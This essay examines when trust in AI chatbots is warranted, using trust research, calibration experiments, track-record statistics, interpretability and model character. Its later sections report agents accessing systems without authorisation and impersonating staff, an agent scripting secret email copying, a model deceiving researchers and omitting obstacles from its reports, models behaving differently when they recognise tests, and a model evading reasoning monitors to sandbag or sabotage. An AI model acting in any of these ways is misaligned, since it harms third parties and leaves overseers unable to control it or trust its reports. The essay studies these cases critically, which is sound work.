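Anyone applying this test must first specify the X in "A trusts B to do X". Jacovi and colleagues call X a *contract*. It may be only an unspoken expectation, but they think anyone discussing trust in an AI should state it. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract.

Ruth never said what she was trusting the chatbot to do. If she was trusting it to name the most likely cause of a swollen calf, "a strained muscle" may have been a good answer. But if she was trusting it to warn her about anything dangerous, the answer was bad because it left out blood clots, even if she really had strained a muscle.

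A contract can also cover accuracy in only some cases. Suppose a lending model is right for 90% of salaried applicants and 10% of self-employed ones. If the groups are the same size, it is right half the time, which is no better than a coin toss. A loan officer who knows the pattern can still trust it with salaried applicants. Jacovi and colleagues use a similar case to argue that trusting a model to be correct depends less on its overall score than on knowing when it will be right.

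Jacovi and colleagues illustrate unwarranted trust with a user who trusts a model because its interface looks good. Well-funded companies tend to have both better interfaces and better models, so a polished app is some evidence of a good model. But if the company swapped in a worse model and kept the app, this user would trust it as much as before. To find out how much trust is warranted, they suggest measuring users' trust, making the model better or worse, and then measuring their trust again.

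Jacovi and colleagues' formal definition is more lenient than this test, because it requires only that some change to the system could in theory change the user's trust. Almost anyone would stop trusting a chatbot that began to answer in gibberish, so almost all trust would meet the definition. It is more useful to ask how small a decline in the system would reduce the user's trust, and how quickly. Timing matters because good evidence can go out of date. Jacovi and colleagues accept a degree from a demanding medical school as a legitimate reason to trust a doctor, but a doctor whose eyesight later fails still has the degree.

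Trust can be *calibrated*, meaning that its strength matches how reliable the system is at the task, without being warranted. For example, someone might trust a chatbot only because of its pleasant design, and the chatbot might happen to deserve exactly that much trust. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* describes misplaced trust as a mismatch between people's trusting actions and an AI's trustworthiness. By that standard, this person's trust is not misplaced, but it would become so if the chatbot got worse.

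### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See describe several ways trust can fit a system well or badly. *Calibration* is the overall match between trust and capability, and *resolution* is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Trust has *functional specificity* if it attaches to particular functions and not just to the system as a whole. It has *temporal specificity* if it follows changes in the system's capability.

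Suppose a chatbot answers equal numbers of questions about three subjects, and three users estimate how often it is right. The figures are invented.

| | Recipes | Tax | Symptoms | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual accuracy | 98% | 85% | 60% | 81% |
| Anna's estimate | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Ben's estimate | 83% | 81% | 79% | 81% |
| Carla's estimate | 95% | 84% | 64% | 81% |

All three users are right about the chatbot's average accuracy. Anna's trust has no functional specificity, since she has a single opinion of the whole system. Ben knows which subjects the chatbot handles better, but his trust has poor resolution, because a 38-point difference in accuracy changes his estimate by only 4 points. Both overestimate its accuracy on symptoms by about 20 points, and mistakes there could hurt them most.

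Carla's expectations are close to the chatbot's actual accuracy on every subject. But if an update cut its accuracy on symptoms to 40% and she went on expecting 64%, her trust would lack temporal specificity. Lee and See mention the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and then ran aground.

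### How well people calibrate

A robot experiment suggested that people can be very bad at judging whether to trust a particular machine. In the study, 26 people followed a robot to a meeting room, and the robot guided half of them badly (Robinette, Li and colleagues, *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, 2016). A hidden researcher controlled the robot, which sometimes entered the wrong room and went round in circles on the way (Georgia Tech Research Institute, *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?*, 2016). The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, setting off an alarm. The robot pointed to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway everyone had come in by, and all 26 people followed it.

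In small follow-up studies, the robot made worse mistakes. When it pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, most people still didn't leave the way they had come in.

People were just as likely to follow the robot when it performed worse, so their trust looks unwarranted. But following a robot through smoke isn't a pure measure of trust, and some participants may have assumed that a university wouldn't put them in real danger. The researchers suggested that the robot had become an authority figure to people under time pressure. In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes.

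More recent experiments have come closer to Ruth's situation. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, one of which is almost exactly the test that Jacovi and colleagues proposed. Students answered 30 reasoning questions, and about half the students then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot. In the first four conversations, the chatbot always argued for the right answer with some students and for the wrong answer with others. In the fifth, it argued with every student against a correct answer that the student had been very confident about.

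When students learned the correct answer after each conversation, the chatbot with the good record talked 67% out of their correct answer, compared with 21% for the chatbot with the bad record. When they didn't, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. So students' trust responded to the chatbot's reliability only when they learned the correct answers.

The 67% also shows how a good record can mislead. These students had sensibly learned to trust a chatbot that had always been right, which made them easier to deceive when it changed.

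In another of the experiments, students who got no feedback still noticed some difference between a chatbot that had always been wrong and one that had always been right. On a scale from 1 to 7 for how often the chatbot had been wrong, they rated the first 4.0 and the second 3.0. Yet in the final conversation the two versions persuaded them about equally often, 89% and 90% of the time. Students also tended to start with high trust and lose it when they saw mistakes.

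Unlike ordinary chatbots, these were told to persuade people and allowed to lie. The students had little to lose by being wrong, and Jacovi and colleagues argue that an experiment without risk doesn't measure trust. Ruth had more reason to be careful, but she was also less likely to find out whether the chatbot was right, since a calf can get better by itself.

People can also think a system has become better or worse when its accuracy hasn't changed. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) asked people to review and correct the output of systems whose accuracy stayed constant. Participants thought a system that found objects in images was getting worse, and that one that sorted texts by topic was getting better. Carla might therefore think a system had become worse after an update that changed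 nothing, or miss a real decline.

Knowing the subject does not reliably help people judge an AI's advice. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) reports that health workers accepted more than half of the incorrect advice they got from chatbots, even in cases with little ambiguity. When the chatbot presented itself as a friend, they accepted 90% of its incorrect advice.

People do better at adjusting their trust to the task. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students used an AI agent that could read files and send emails. The students were happy to let it search files or plan a schedule, but they trusted it least when it emailed a professor, which they could not undo. Some were unhappy when it acted without showing them what it would do, even if they rated the result a success. In Jacovi and colleagues' terms, the agent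 had kept a contract about quality but broken one about permission. The study didn't compare the students' trust with the agent's actual reliability on each task, so it is better evidence that trust varies by task than that it matches reliability.

Researchers have tried to improve calibration with explanations and other changes to how systems present advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people followed good advice and rejected bad advice. Interventions helped in seven studies, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six. They also warn that neither trust ratings nor simple agreement with an AI shows whether people rely on it appropriately. Someone who accepts everything from a system that is right 95% of the time will usually get good results, even if they can't spot any of its mistakes.

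### Track record

Lee and See list three kinds of information that can support trust in a machine: how it has performed, how it works, and what its designers meant it to do. For a chatbot, the closest equivalents are its track record, the results of inspecting its internals, and the character its developers have tried to give it.

Jacovi and colleagues call trust based on a system's behaviour *extrinsic*, and trust based on its visible reasoning *intrinsic*. Similarly, a patient might trust a doctor because the doctor has a long history of correct diagnoses, or because she supports her opinion with respectable studies.

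A track record without failures shows less than people might expect. After a large number n of independent, representative trials with no failures, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. A system that fails each trial with probability p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of completing n trials without a failure. Setting that chance to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

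If a system completes 3,000 trials without failing, we can be about 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000. Showing with the same confidence that a chatbot fails seriously in fewer than one conversation in 10 million would take about 30 million conversations without a serious failure. A person who has ten conversations a week would need almost 58,000 years to have that many. A company with 1.2 billion such users would reach that number in 25 minutes, but someone would still have to check the conversations for failures.

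A year of Ruth's conversations, about 520, could show only that the failure rate is below roughly one in 170. If only five of these were about health, she would learn almost nothing about the AI's medical advice, because five good answers are compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%. This figure comes from an exact calculation, as the rule of three is too rough for such small numbers.

Even these figures hold only if Ruth would recognise every failure. If she notices only half of them, a clean record of n conversations supports a limit of about 6/n instead of 3/n. Medical errors are easy to miss, because people often recover from minor complaints whatever advice they follow.

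The trials also have to resemble the cases that matter, and the system has to stay the same. Jacovi and colleagues compare records of real use with test sets built by researchers. The records are realistic, but nobody controls what they contain, so they may include hardly any cases of blood clots. Researchers can include many such cases in a test set, but they may be tidier than what worried people actually type. A test set must also measure the behavior promised in the contract. For example, asking a chatbot to name the most likely cause of sore legs in a hundred cases is a poor test of whether it warns people about a rare, dangerous cause.

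Within these limits, a track record is the best evidence about routine tasks. People can use it without knowing how the system works, and it includes every kind of failure that the checker can recognise. But it supports predictions only about cases like those already seen. Ruth's record with recipes is weak evidence about the chatbot's answers on symptoms, and her record with both is weak evidence about what it would do if a clinic paid for referrals. A track record may also overstate how well a model behaves if the model can detect when someone is testing it.

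### Inspecting the system

Inspecting a system could reveal how it would behave in situations nobody has tested. Suppose a clinic assessed swollen legs using a decision tree with a dozen questions on topics such as recent surgery and long flights. A doctor could read every branch in a few minutes. If one branch sent a patient home after a long flight without further questions, she would see the mistake even if no such patient had ever come in.

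According to Jacovi and colleagues, a person gains intrinsic trust in this way only if she understands how the system really reaches its decisions and that process matches her idea of how such decisions should be made. Ruth could read the decision tree too, but its simplicity would help her little because she wouldn't know which questions it should contain. She could still reject some bad processes without medical training, such as one that based its diagnosis on the number of commas in her message.

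An explanation should also reduce the need to monitor the system. In Ferrario and Loi's (2022) account of medical AI, trust involves not monitoring, and an explanation supports trust by helping to justify the belief that the system is trustworthy, and so the decision to stop checking it. An explanation that merely makes a doctor feel comfortable doesn't justify that belief. Jacovi and colleagues cite research in which a tool's interface increased doctors' confidence without significantly improving their accuracy, and an experiment in which even data scientists developed unwarranted trust.

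A large language model's behaviour comes from billions of unlabelled numbers, so nobody can read it as a doctor can read a small decision tree, but researchers can find some meaningful patterns in them. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) identified directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to malice, sycophancy and making things up. They used these directions to monitor changes in a model's personality and to predict which training data would cause unwanted changes. With such a tool, a developer might notice before any user that an update had made a chatbot more flattering.

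The more of the system inspectors understand, the more situations this evidence covers. A complete account of the mechanism would cover every situation in which the mechanism stayed the same. A partial account covers much less, because a model can have low activity along a known direction for flattery and still flatter people through a mechanism nobody has identified. Inspectors are also most likely to find the problems they thought to look for. Even a sound process can produce a wrong answer if the model has learned something false about blood clots.

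### Stable character

Ruth is confident that her sister would put Ruth's health ahead of a secret commission from a clinic, though her sister has never faced that choice. Ruth has seen her own up to mistakes, refuse to lie for a friend and give people advice they didn't want. If honesty explains all of these, her sister should also act honestly in a situation that resembles none of them.

An AI's record on a task helps predict how it will do the same task again. Someone judging its character can combine observations from very different situations, on the assumption that the same values produced the behaviour in each. If a chatbot had values that held across situations, its candour about Ruth's cooking and her quarrels would be some evidence about how it would handle a referral fee.

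Trust based on character may also survive isolated mistakes better. According to research on close relationships cited by Lee and See, trust is less fragile when it rests on understanding someone's motives than when it rests only on reliable performance. Good motives don't guarantee competence, so an honest chatbot could still be wrong about a calf. But it would say when it was guessing, giving Ruth a reason to call a doctor.

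All this assumes that the chatbot has stable values. A model might have learned to be candid about medicine and evasive about money, with no general trait behind either habit. Psychologists disagree about how consistent even people are across situations, and a software update could also change a chatbot's behavior overnight.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues found evidence that a model's traits are connected. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave users code with security flaws and didn't mention the flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original almost never did. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security.

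This result supports the idea that models have something like character, because training them in one kind of bad conduct changed their behaviour in many other areas. It also shows how easily that character can change. Someone who knew the original GPT-4o well would have been badly wrong about how the retrained one would behave.

A model's persona can also shift within a single conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely three open models kept to their usual role as a helpful assistant. In simulated conversations about coding, the models stayed close to it, but they tended to drift away when the user was emotionally vulnerable or asked them to reflect on their own nature. Drift made harmful replies more likely, and limiting it inside the model made the model's behaviour steadier. If these findings hold for commercial chatbots, Ruth's conversations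 about recipes are poor evidence of how her chatbot will behave when she is most upset.

Personality questionnaires suggest even less stability. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, tested 25 open models and found that just reordering the questions could change the results considerably. Larger models were only slightly more consistent. But a model's answers to a questionnaire may be a poor guide to how it behaves, just as people who describe themselves as punctual may often be late.

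Current models seem to have enough character to help predict how they will behave in ordinary conversations. I wouldn't rely on character alone where a failure would be serious, especially after an update or in the kinds of conversation that cause drift.

Some developers now say publicly what character they are aiming for. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, which describes the values it wants them to have. Anthropic generally prefers cultivating values and judgement to imposing strict rules, partly because training a model on a narrow behaviour might affect how it behaves more broadly. It worries, for example, that a model taught to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when this doesn't serve the person, might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the people it talks to. The experiment with insecure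 code suggests this worry is reasonable.

The constitution also says that Claude should be an AI that people "can rightly trust given the evidence they have available". This is a higher standard than being trustworthy. Suppose Ruth's chatbot became convinced that she was in danger and secretly contacted her doctor against her wishes. The chatbot might be right, and Ruth might agree if she knew everything it knew. But she couldn't distinguish it from a chatbot that was equally convinced but wrong. Anthropic wants Claude to avoid acting on its own in high-stakes ways that people can't verify, even when it has good reasons.

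A chatbot that met this standard would be easier to trust, because people would need evidence only of its restraint, not of its wisdom in every unforeseen situation. They would still need that evidence, because a constitution shows only what a company is trying to achieve. Anthropic acknowledges that its training methods are imperfect and that Claude may not fit the constitution's description in every respect. The constitution is useful as evidence mainly because it gives outsiders stated commitments to check Claude's behaviour against.

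### What an ordinary user can find out

Ruth can gather some of this evidence herself. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) points out that chatbot users can quickly compare an answer with other sources, ask for a new answer, or ask the chatbot to explain its reasoning. Comparing the answer with a hospital's website is the best of these checks, because the website doesn't share the chatbot's mistakes. A second answer can reveal that the chatbot is unsure, but it may repeat the same error. An explanation gives Ruth something to check, but a chatbot can usually explain a wrong answer fluently.

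That fluency is a problem because, according to *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), users often judge answers by how plausible they sound. Based on a study of 192 people, the paper recommends that users check more in some contexts than in others. For Ruth, that would mean leaving a soup recipe unchecked but always checking advice about symptoms.

She could also create the feedback that made the difference in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. If she asked the chatbot 30 medical questions and her sister, the nurse, checked the answers and found no mistakes, she could be fairly confident that the chatbot was wrong less than about 10% of the time on similar questions. That would be good enough for deciding whether to ice a bruise, but not for ruling out a blood clot.

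She can test some of its character too. To find out whether it flatters her, she could describe a quarrel with her sister from her own point of view, then start a new conversation and describe it from her sister's. If the chatbot sided with the narrator both times, she would have reason to discount its agreement with her on past evenings.

But Ruth can't find out how often the chatbot fails across millions of conversations, what happens inside the model, or how it behaves with people very different from her. This evidence has to come from developers, independent researchers and auditors. Jacovi and colleagues accept expert opinion as a legitimate source of trust in an AI, but note that deciding which experts to believe is a matter of trust between people. Ruth would also need to know which version of the chatbot the experts tested, and whether they tested it on questions like hers.

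## Whether trust in an AI could be complete

Even if experts tested the right version of Ruth's chatbot on questions like hers and it did very well, she might still wonder whether she could ever trust it fully. The argument about goodwill is about the full kind of trust, but full trust can also mean trust in every domain, or trust without checking. People often stop checking, at least within narrow limits.

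### Anaesthetists and ropes

A patient having an operation lets an anaesthetist make her unconscious. She then can't check anything or object if something goes wrong, and most patients accept this readily. A climber hanging from a rope is in much the same position. Within these tasks their trust is about as complete as trust gets, although the patient's trust in the anaesthetist doesn't extend to unrelated work such as accounting.

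People who trust an anaesthetic or a rope aren't certain it is safe, since anaesthetics occasionally kill people and ropes occasionally break. On the standard definition, trust requires vulnerability, so someone who knew that nothing could go wrong couldn't trust at all. Nobody can prove an AI safe, but that isn't enough to rule out trusting it without checks.

It can also be reasonable to stop checking while some risk remains. Suppose, with invented figures, that a radiologist's second reading of a scan costs £10 and would catch every tumour an AI missed. If the AI misses one tumour in every 5,000 scans, rereading every scan costs £50,000 for each tumour found, which a hospital might be willing to pay. If the AI misses one in 5 million, finding each tumour costs £50 million, and the hospital could save far more lives by spending the money on something else.

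But the patient can stop checking partly because other people still check. Monitors track her pulse and oxygen, and a licensing body would probably notice if one anaesthetist's patients kept dying. Many patients never think about the monitors, but few would want the hospital to switch them off. The rope's manufacturer tested samples, and sensible climbers discard a rope after a bad fall. "Trust without checks" can therefore mean that the person who trusts doesn't check, or that nobody does.

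### Trust in every domain

Nobody is good at everything, and people don't trust even themselves in every situation. Someone who plans to drink, for example, may give her car keys to a friend.

A person's good intentions can extend to more areas of life than their abilities. Ruth might reasonably trust her sister never to cheat her about money, health or anything else. Moral trust between people can therefore be nearly complete in scope, although performance trust can't. To deserve the same moral trust, an AI would need to keep good values in situations nobody had tested, and current models' characters don't seem stable enough for that.

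A more modest form of trust across all domains is easier to defend. A family doctor can't treat every illness, but her patients can bring her any complaint because she will tell them when they need someone else. If a chatbot reliably admitted when it didn't know, Ruth could trust it on any subject either to answer well or to warn her.

Complete trust in an AI would require it to report honestly on its work. Honest reporting was one of the problems with GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to launch in October 2026 but decided not to release. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that in internal tests the model had tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems,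 as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation or for how it reported its work to users.

OpenAI did release the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra. According to its safety documentation, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. A doctor who didn't mention that she had been unable to do a blood test would be hard to trust with any complaint. The findings concern the ability that this modest kind of trust relies on most, though they don't show that a chatbot hides its doubts about a swollen calf, since reporting on a task is different from answering a question.

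Some tasks should not be delegated even to a perfectly honest and capable AI. A voter might believe that an AI would choose a better candidate than she would, and still be wrong to let it cast her vote. Similarly, an apology that an AI composed and sent for her would hardly count as an apology. Because it matters in some domains that people do the thing themselves, no one deserves trust in every domain.

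### Agents that exceeded their authority

Other models besides GPT-6.1 Astra also failed to stay within limits. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in the unauthorised access to Hugging Face. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that by September Anthropic had found four cases in which its models accessed other organisations' systems without permission. In *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, the research group Epoch AI describes three events in October in which agents in an outside company's safety evaluation probed the group's site and impersonated staff, but reached no private data.

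In November OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that the agent never ran them. California has since sued OpenAI, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general alleges 80 incidents showed a "loss of control". A court may disagree about some of them.

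None of these reports gives the number of tasks that agents completed without trouble, so we can't calculate a failure rate from them. Several of the incidents also happened in tests of hacking skills, where developers had encouraged models to find ways around obstacles. The incidents are poor evidence about whether a chatbot can recognise a strained muscle, but much better evidence against trusting agents in every domain, because the agents were often very capable and their mistakes were about what they were allowed to do.

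### Tests that no person could take

An AI could earn more trust than any person in one respect, because researchers can repeat a test on it under the same conditions. Ruth can't find out for certain what her sister would do if a clinic offered her sister a secret commission. Her sister might face that choice once in her life, and if Ruth staged it as a test, she couldn't repeat it because her sister would remember. Researchers can put copies of a model in the same situation thousands of times, with and without the commission, and no copy needs to remember the others.

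OpenAI did something similar with GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. The company simulated more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its programming tool, which is far more than an employer could give a job applicant before her first day. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

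Trusting an AI system without checks means assuming it will behave as well when nobody is watching. Tests are good evidence of this only if the model behaves the same way outside them, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a 2025 study by the evaluation company Apollo Research with OpenAI, trained two models, o3 and o4-mini, to avoid *covert actions*, such as deliberately hiding relevant information. Across 26 tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the models also mentioned being in a test more often, rising from 2.3% to 4.5% of the time for o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% for o4-mini. The Decoder reports that covert actions increased when the researchers removed this awareness from a model's written reasoning and decreased when they added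 it.

Some of the improvement therefore probably occurred because the models recognised they were being tested. The test awareness they expressed in writing is unlikely to explain most of it, since o3's covert actions fell by 12.6 percentage points while its mentions of testing rose by only 2.2. But a model might recognise a test without mentioning it.

By the time Apollo tested Astra, recognition of tests was common enough to spoil the results. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment, as quoted in Transformer, a publication about AI.

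*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the test measured whether models respected warnings, and that the gaps ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models said they were being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

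Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but its guess about the test's purpose mattered. Models that guessed correctly succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% for those that thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they thought the warning was a trick.

This is evidence against the simple fear that models behave well only when someone is watching. It comes from OpenAI's own researchers, who matched tests with real cases only approximately, but OpenAI benefits from flattering test scores and had little reason to invent this result. The test scores are still unreliable. If every model did 20 points worse in tests, researchers could add 20 points to each score, but the gaps vary from 10 to 37 points, so they can't tell how much to add for a new model.

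Models can also mistake reality for a test. In some of the 2026 incidents, according to TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, developers had told models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet. A model that expects tests could make the same mistake as an employee who stays at her desk during a real fire because she has sat through fifty drills.

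A perfect score on a safety test is also limited evidence that a model can be trusted. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a very difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards it has in normal use, did so 48% of the time, and Astra never did. But Transformer reports that Astra did go out of bounds when the UK government's AI Security Institute simulated similar conditions. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, suspected that OpenAI had fixed specific misbehaviours without fixing their cause. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

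### Reading a model's reasoning

If test scores are hard to interpret, researchers can try to read a model's reasoning. Many recent models write it out before they answer, in what developers call a *chain of thought*. A monitor, usually another AI, can search this text for signs of deception. According to Gizmodo, a 2025 paper co-written by several OpenAI researchers described this method as valuable but "fragile".

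Monitoring a model's written reasoning has since become less dependable. OpenAI found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Forkast reports that the measure of this control rose from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% for Astra. When researchers pushed Astra to evade their monitors, it could deliberately do badly in a test, and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks, without being caught. OpenAI saw no sign that Astra hides coded messages in ordinary text.

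These findings mostly show what Astra can do when researchers ask it to hide something, and OpenAI's other tests suggest that it breaks safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. But the ability to hide things matters even if Astra never uses it. Discovering that a friend is a superb liar doesn't show that she has lied to you, but it makes her calm denials weaker evidence. Astra may therefore deserve more trust than its predecessor even though people have less reason to trust it.

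The trend toward models whose reasoning is harder to monitor may be more worrying than Astra itself. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts objected to Astra's design because other companies might take it further and produce models whose reasoning nobody can read. According to its documentation, GPT-6.2 Astra evades monitoring of its reasoning better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, promised at Astra's launch that the company would "withhold scaling" if its ability to monitor models declined beyond a certain level, but as Transformer pointed out, it is unclear what that level is.

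Ruth probably never reads her chatbot's reasoning. Like the patient who can ignore the monitors because somebody else is watching them, she relies on others to check it, and she is worse off if those checks start to miss things.

### Copies and updates

The patient is also safer because anaesthetists make different mistakes. Most other anaesthetists wouldn't share a dangerous habit that hers had, whereas all copies of an AI model have the same faults.

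Suppose 10,000 people with blood clots each consult a different doctor, and each doctor has a 5% chance of missing the clot. On average, 500 people will get a wrong answer, and very likely between 450 and 550 will. Now suppose they all consult the same AI, which has a 5% chance of containing a flaw that makes it miss every clot. The average is still 500, but there is a 95% chance that nobody gets a wrong answer and a 5% chance that all 10,000 do.

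Each patient runs the same risk in both cases, so no patient has a reason to trust the AI less than the doctor, but someone responsible for all 10,000 has a strong reason to keep checking it. A second opinion is also less useful with the AI. Two doctors who err independently would both miss a clot only 0.25% of the time, whereas a second copy of the flawed AI would miss every clot the first one missed. Real cases fall between these extremes, because even copies of one model can give different answers to the same question. Asking a different company's model should help more, but the benefit is limited because different models often agree on the same wrong answer.

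Something like this happened in the July incident, in which hundreds of one company's agents took part. But those agents also communicated with each other, so the incident isn't a pure case of identical systems failing in the same way.

Copying also has an advantage. When developers find a fault, they can correct it in every copy at once, whereas a health service cannot retrain all its doctors overnight. But the correction also changes the system that people had come to trust.

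GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, but it got worse at reporting obstacles. It also became easier to trick into helping with harmful requests, which OpenAI partly corrected before release. OpenAI suspected that the agent that wrote scripts to copy email did so because of training meant to make models resist malicious instructions. If so, an attempt to make the model safer in one way made it more dangerous in another. *How we measure alignment*, which OpenAI published in December 2026, acknowledges that the grounds for trusting one generation of models may not be enough for a more capable one, according to a Japanese summary on HeadTopics.

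People change too, but usually slowly enough for their friends to notice. An organisation can get some of the same stability by keeping one version of a model and testing each new one before switching. A hospital that did this could eventually trust its AI within a narrow task much as a climber trusts a rope, although it would have to go without improvements until it switched. Most people who use a chatbot can't keep the same version, as GPT-4o's users discovered.

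### Whether checking is compatible with trust

Developers don't trust their own models without checks. OpenAI monitors everything Astra does with tools inside the company, and the monitoring system alerts staff who can stop the work. Work that didn't yet meet the new safeguards had to wait. According to the Chinese report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* by IT之家, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after one of them got past its network restrictions in September. The company also built a control system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

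A good test of trust is what someone does when monitoring isn't available. When OpenAI couldn't monitor Astra, it stopped the work. By that test, OpenAI doesn't trust Astra with tasks in which an agent could damage other people's systems, and outsiders have even less reason to. But OpenAI's staff might still trust Astra with low-risk requests, such as one for a soup recipe, and so might other people.

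However, checking on someone doesn't always mean distrusting them. After an operation, nurses count the sponges to make sure none is left inside the patient, even if they would choose the same surgeon for their own children. The surgeon has no reason to take offence, because even the most careful person can lose a sponge. But the wife who follows her husband home in a second car suspects him of lying, and he would be right to feel hurt if he saw her.

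OpenAI's monitors look for honest mistakes and for agents that deliberately exceed their instructions, so they resemble both cases. A defender of Astra could point out that banks check cashiers for theft, including the honest ones. A manager can trust a cashier she has known for twenty years and still support the rule, because it also covers cashiers she has never met. This argument is weaker for an AI, because a company that monitors every copy of Astra is checking the same AI each time.

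Someone can trust in Nguyen's unquestioning sense and still check at other times. A driver who has her brakes serviced every spring needn't think about them for the rest of the year. One person can also trust while another checks, as with the anaesthetist. Trust and checking conflict mainly when the same person does both at once.

Users who rely on other people's checks may become careless. OpenAI warns that its monitor may miss misbehaviour or intervene only after harm has happened. Someone who gives an agent access to her email because the company monitors it may trust the monitor more than the company does.

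The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that we should aim for well-placed trust rather than more trust. The investors Bernard Madoff defrauded, for example, would have been better off trusting him less. By this standard, complete trust isn't the ideal, and someone who checks an AI's answers only when a mistake could hurt her may be trusting it as well as anyone could.

O'Neill doesn't think more checking is always better either. She has criticised accountability systems that overload professionals with targets and paperwork but don't help the public judge who deserves trust. The same could happen with AI if developers publish hundreds of pages of test results that people like Ruth can't use.
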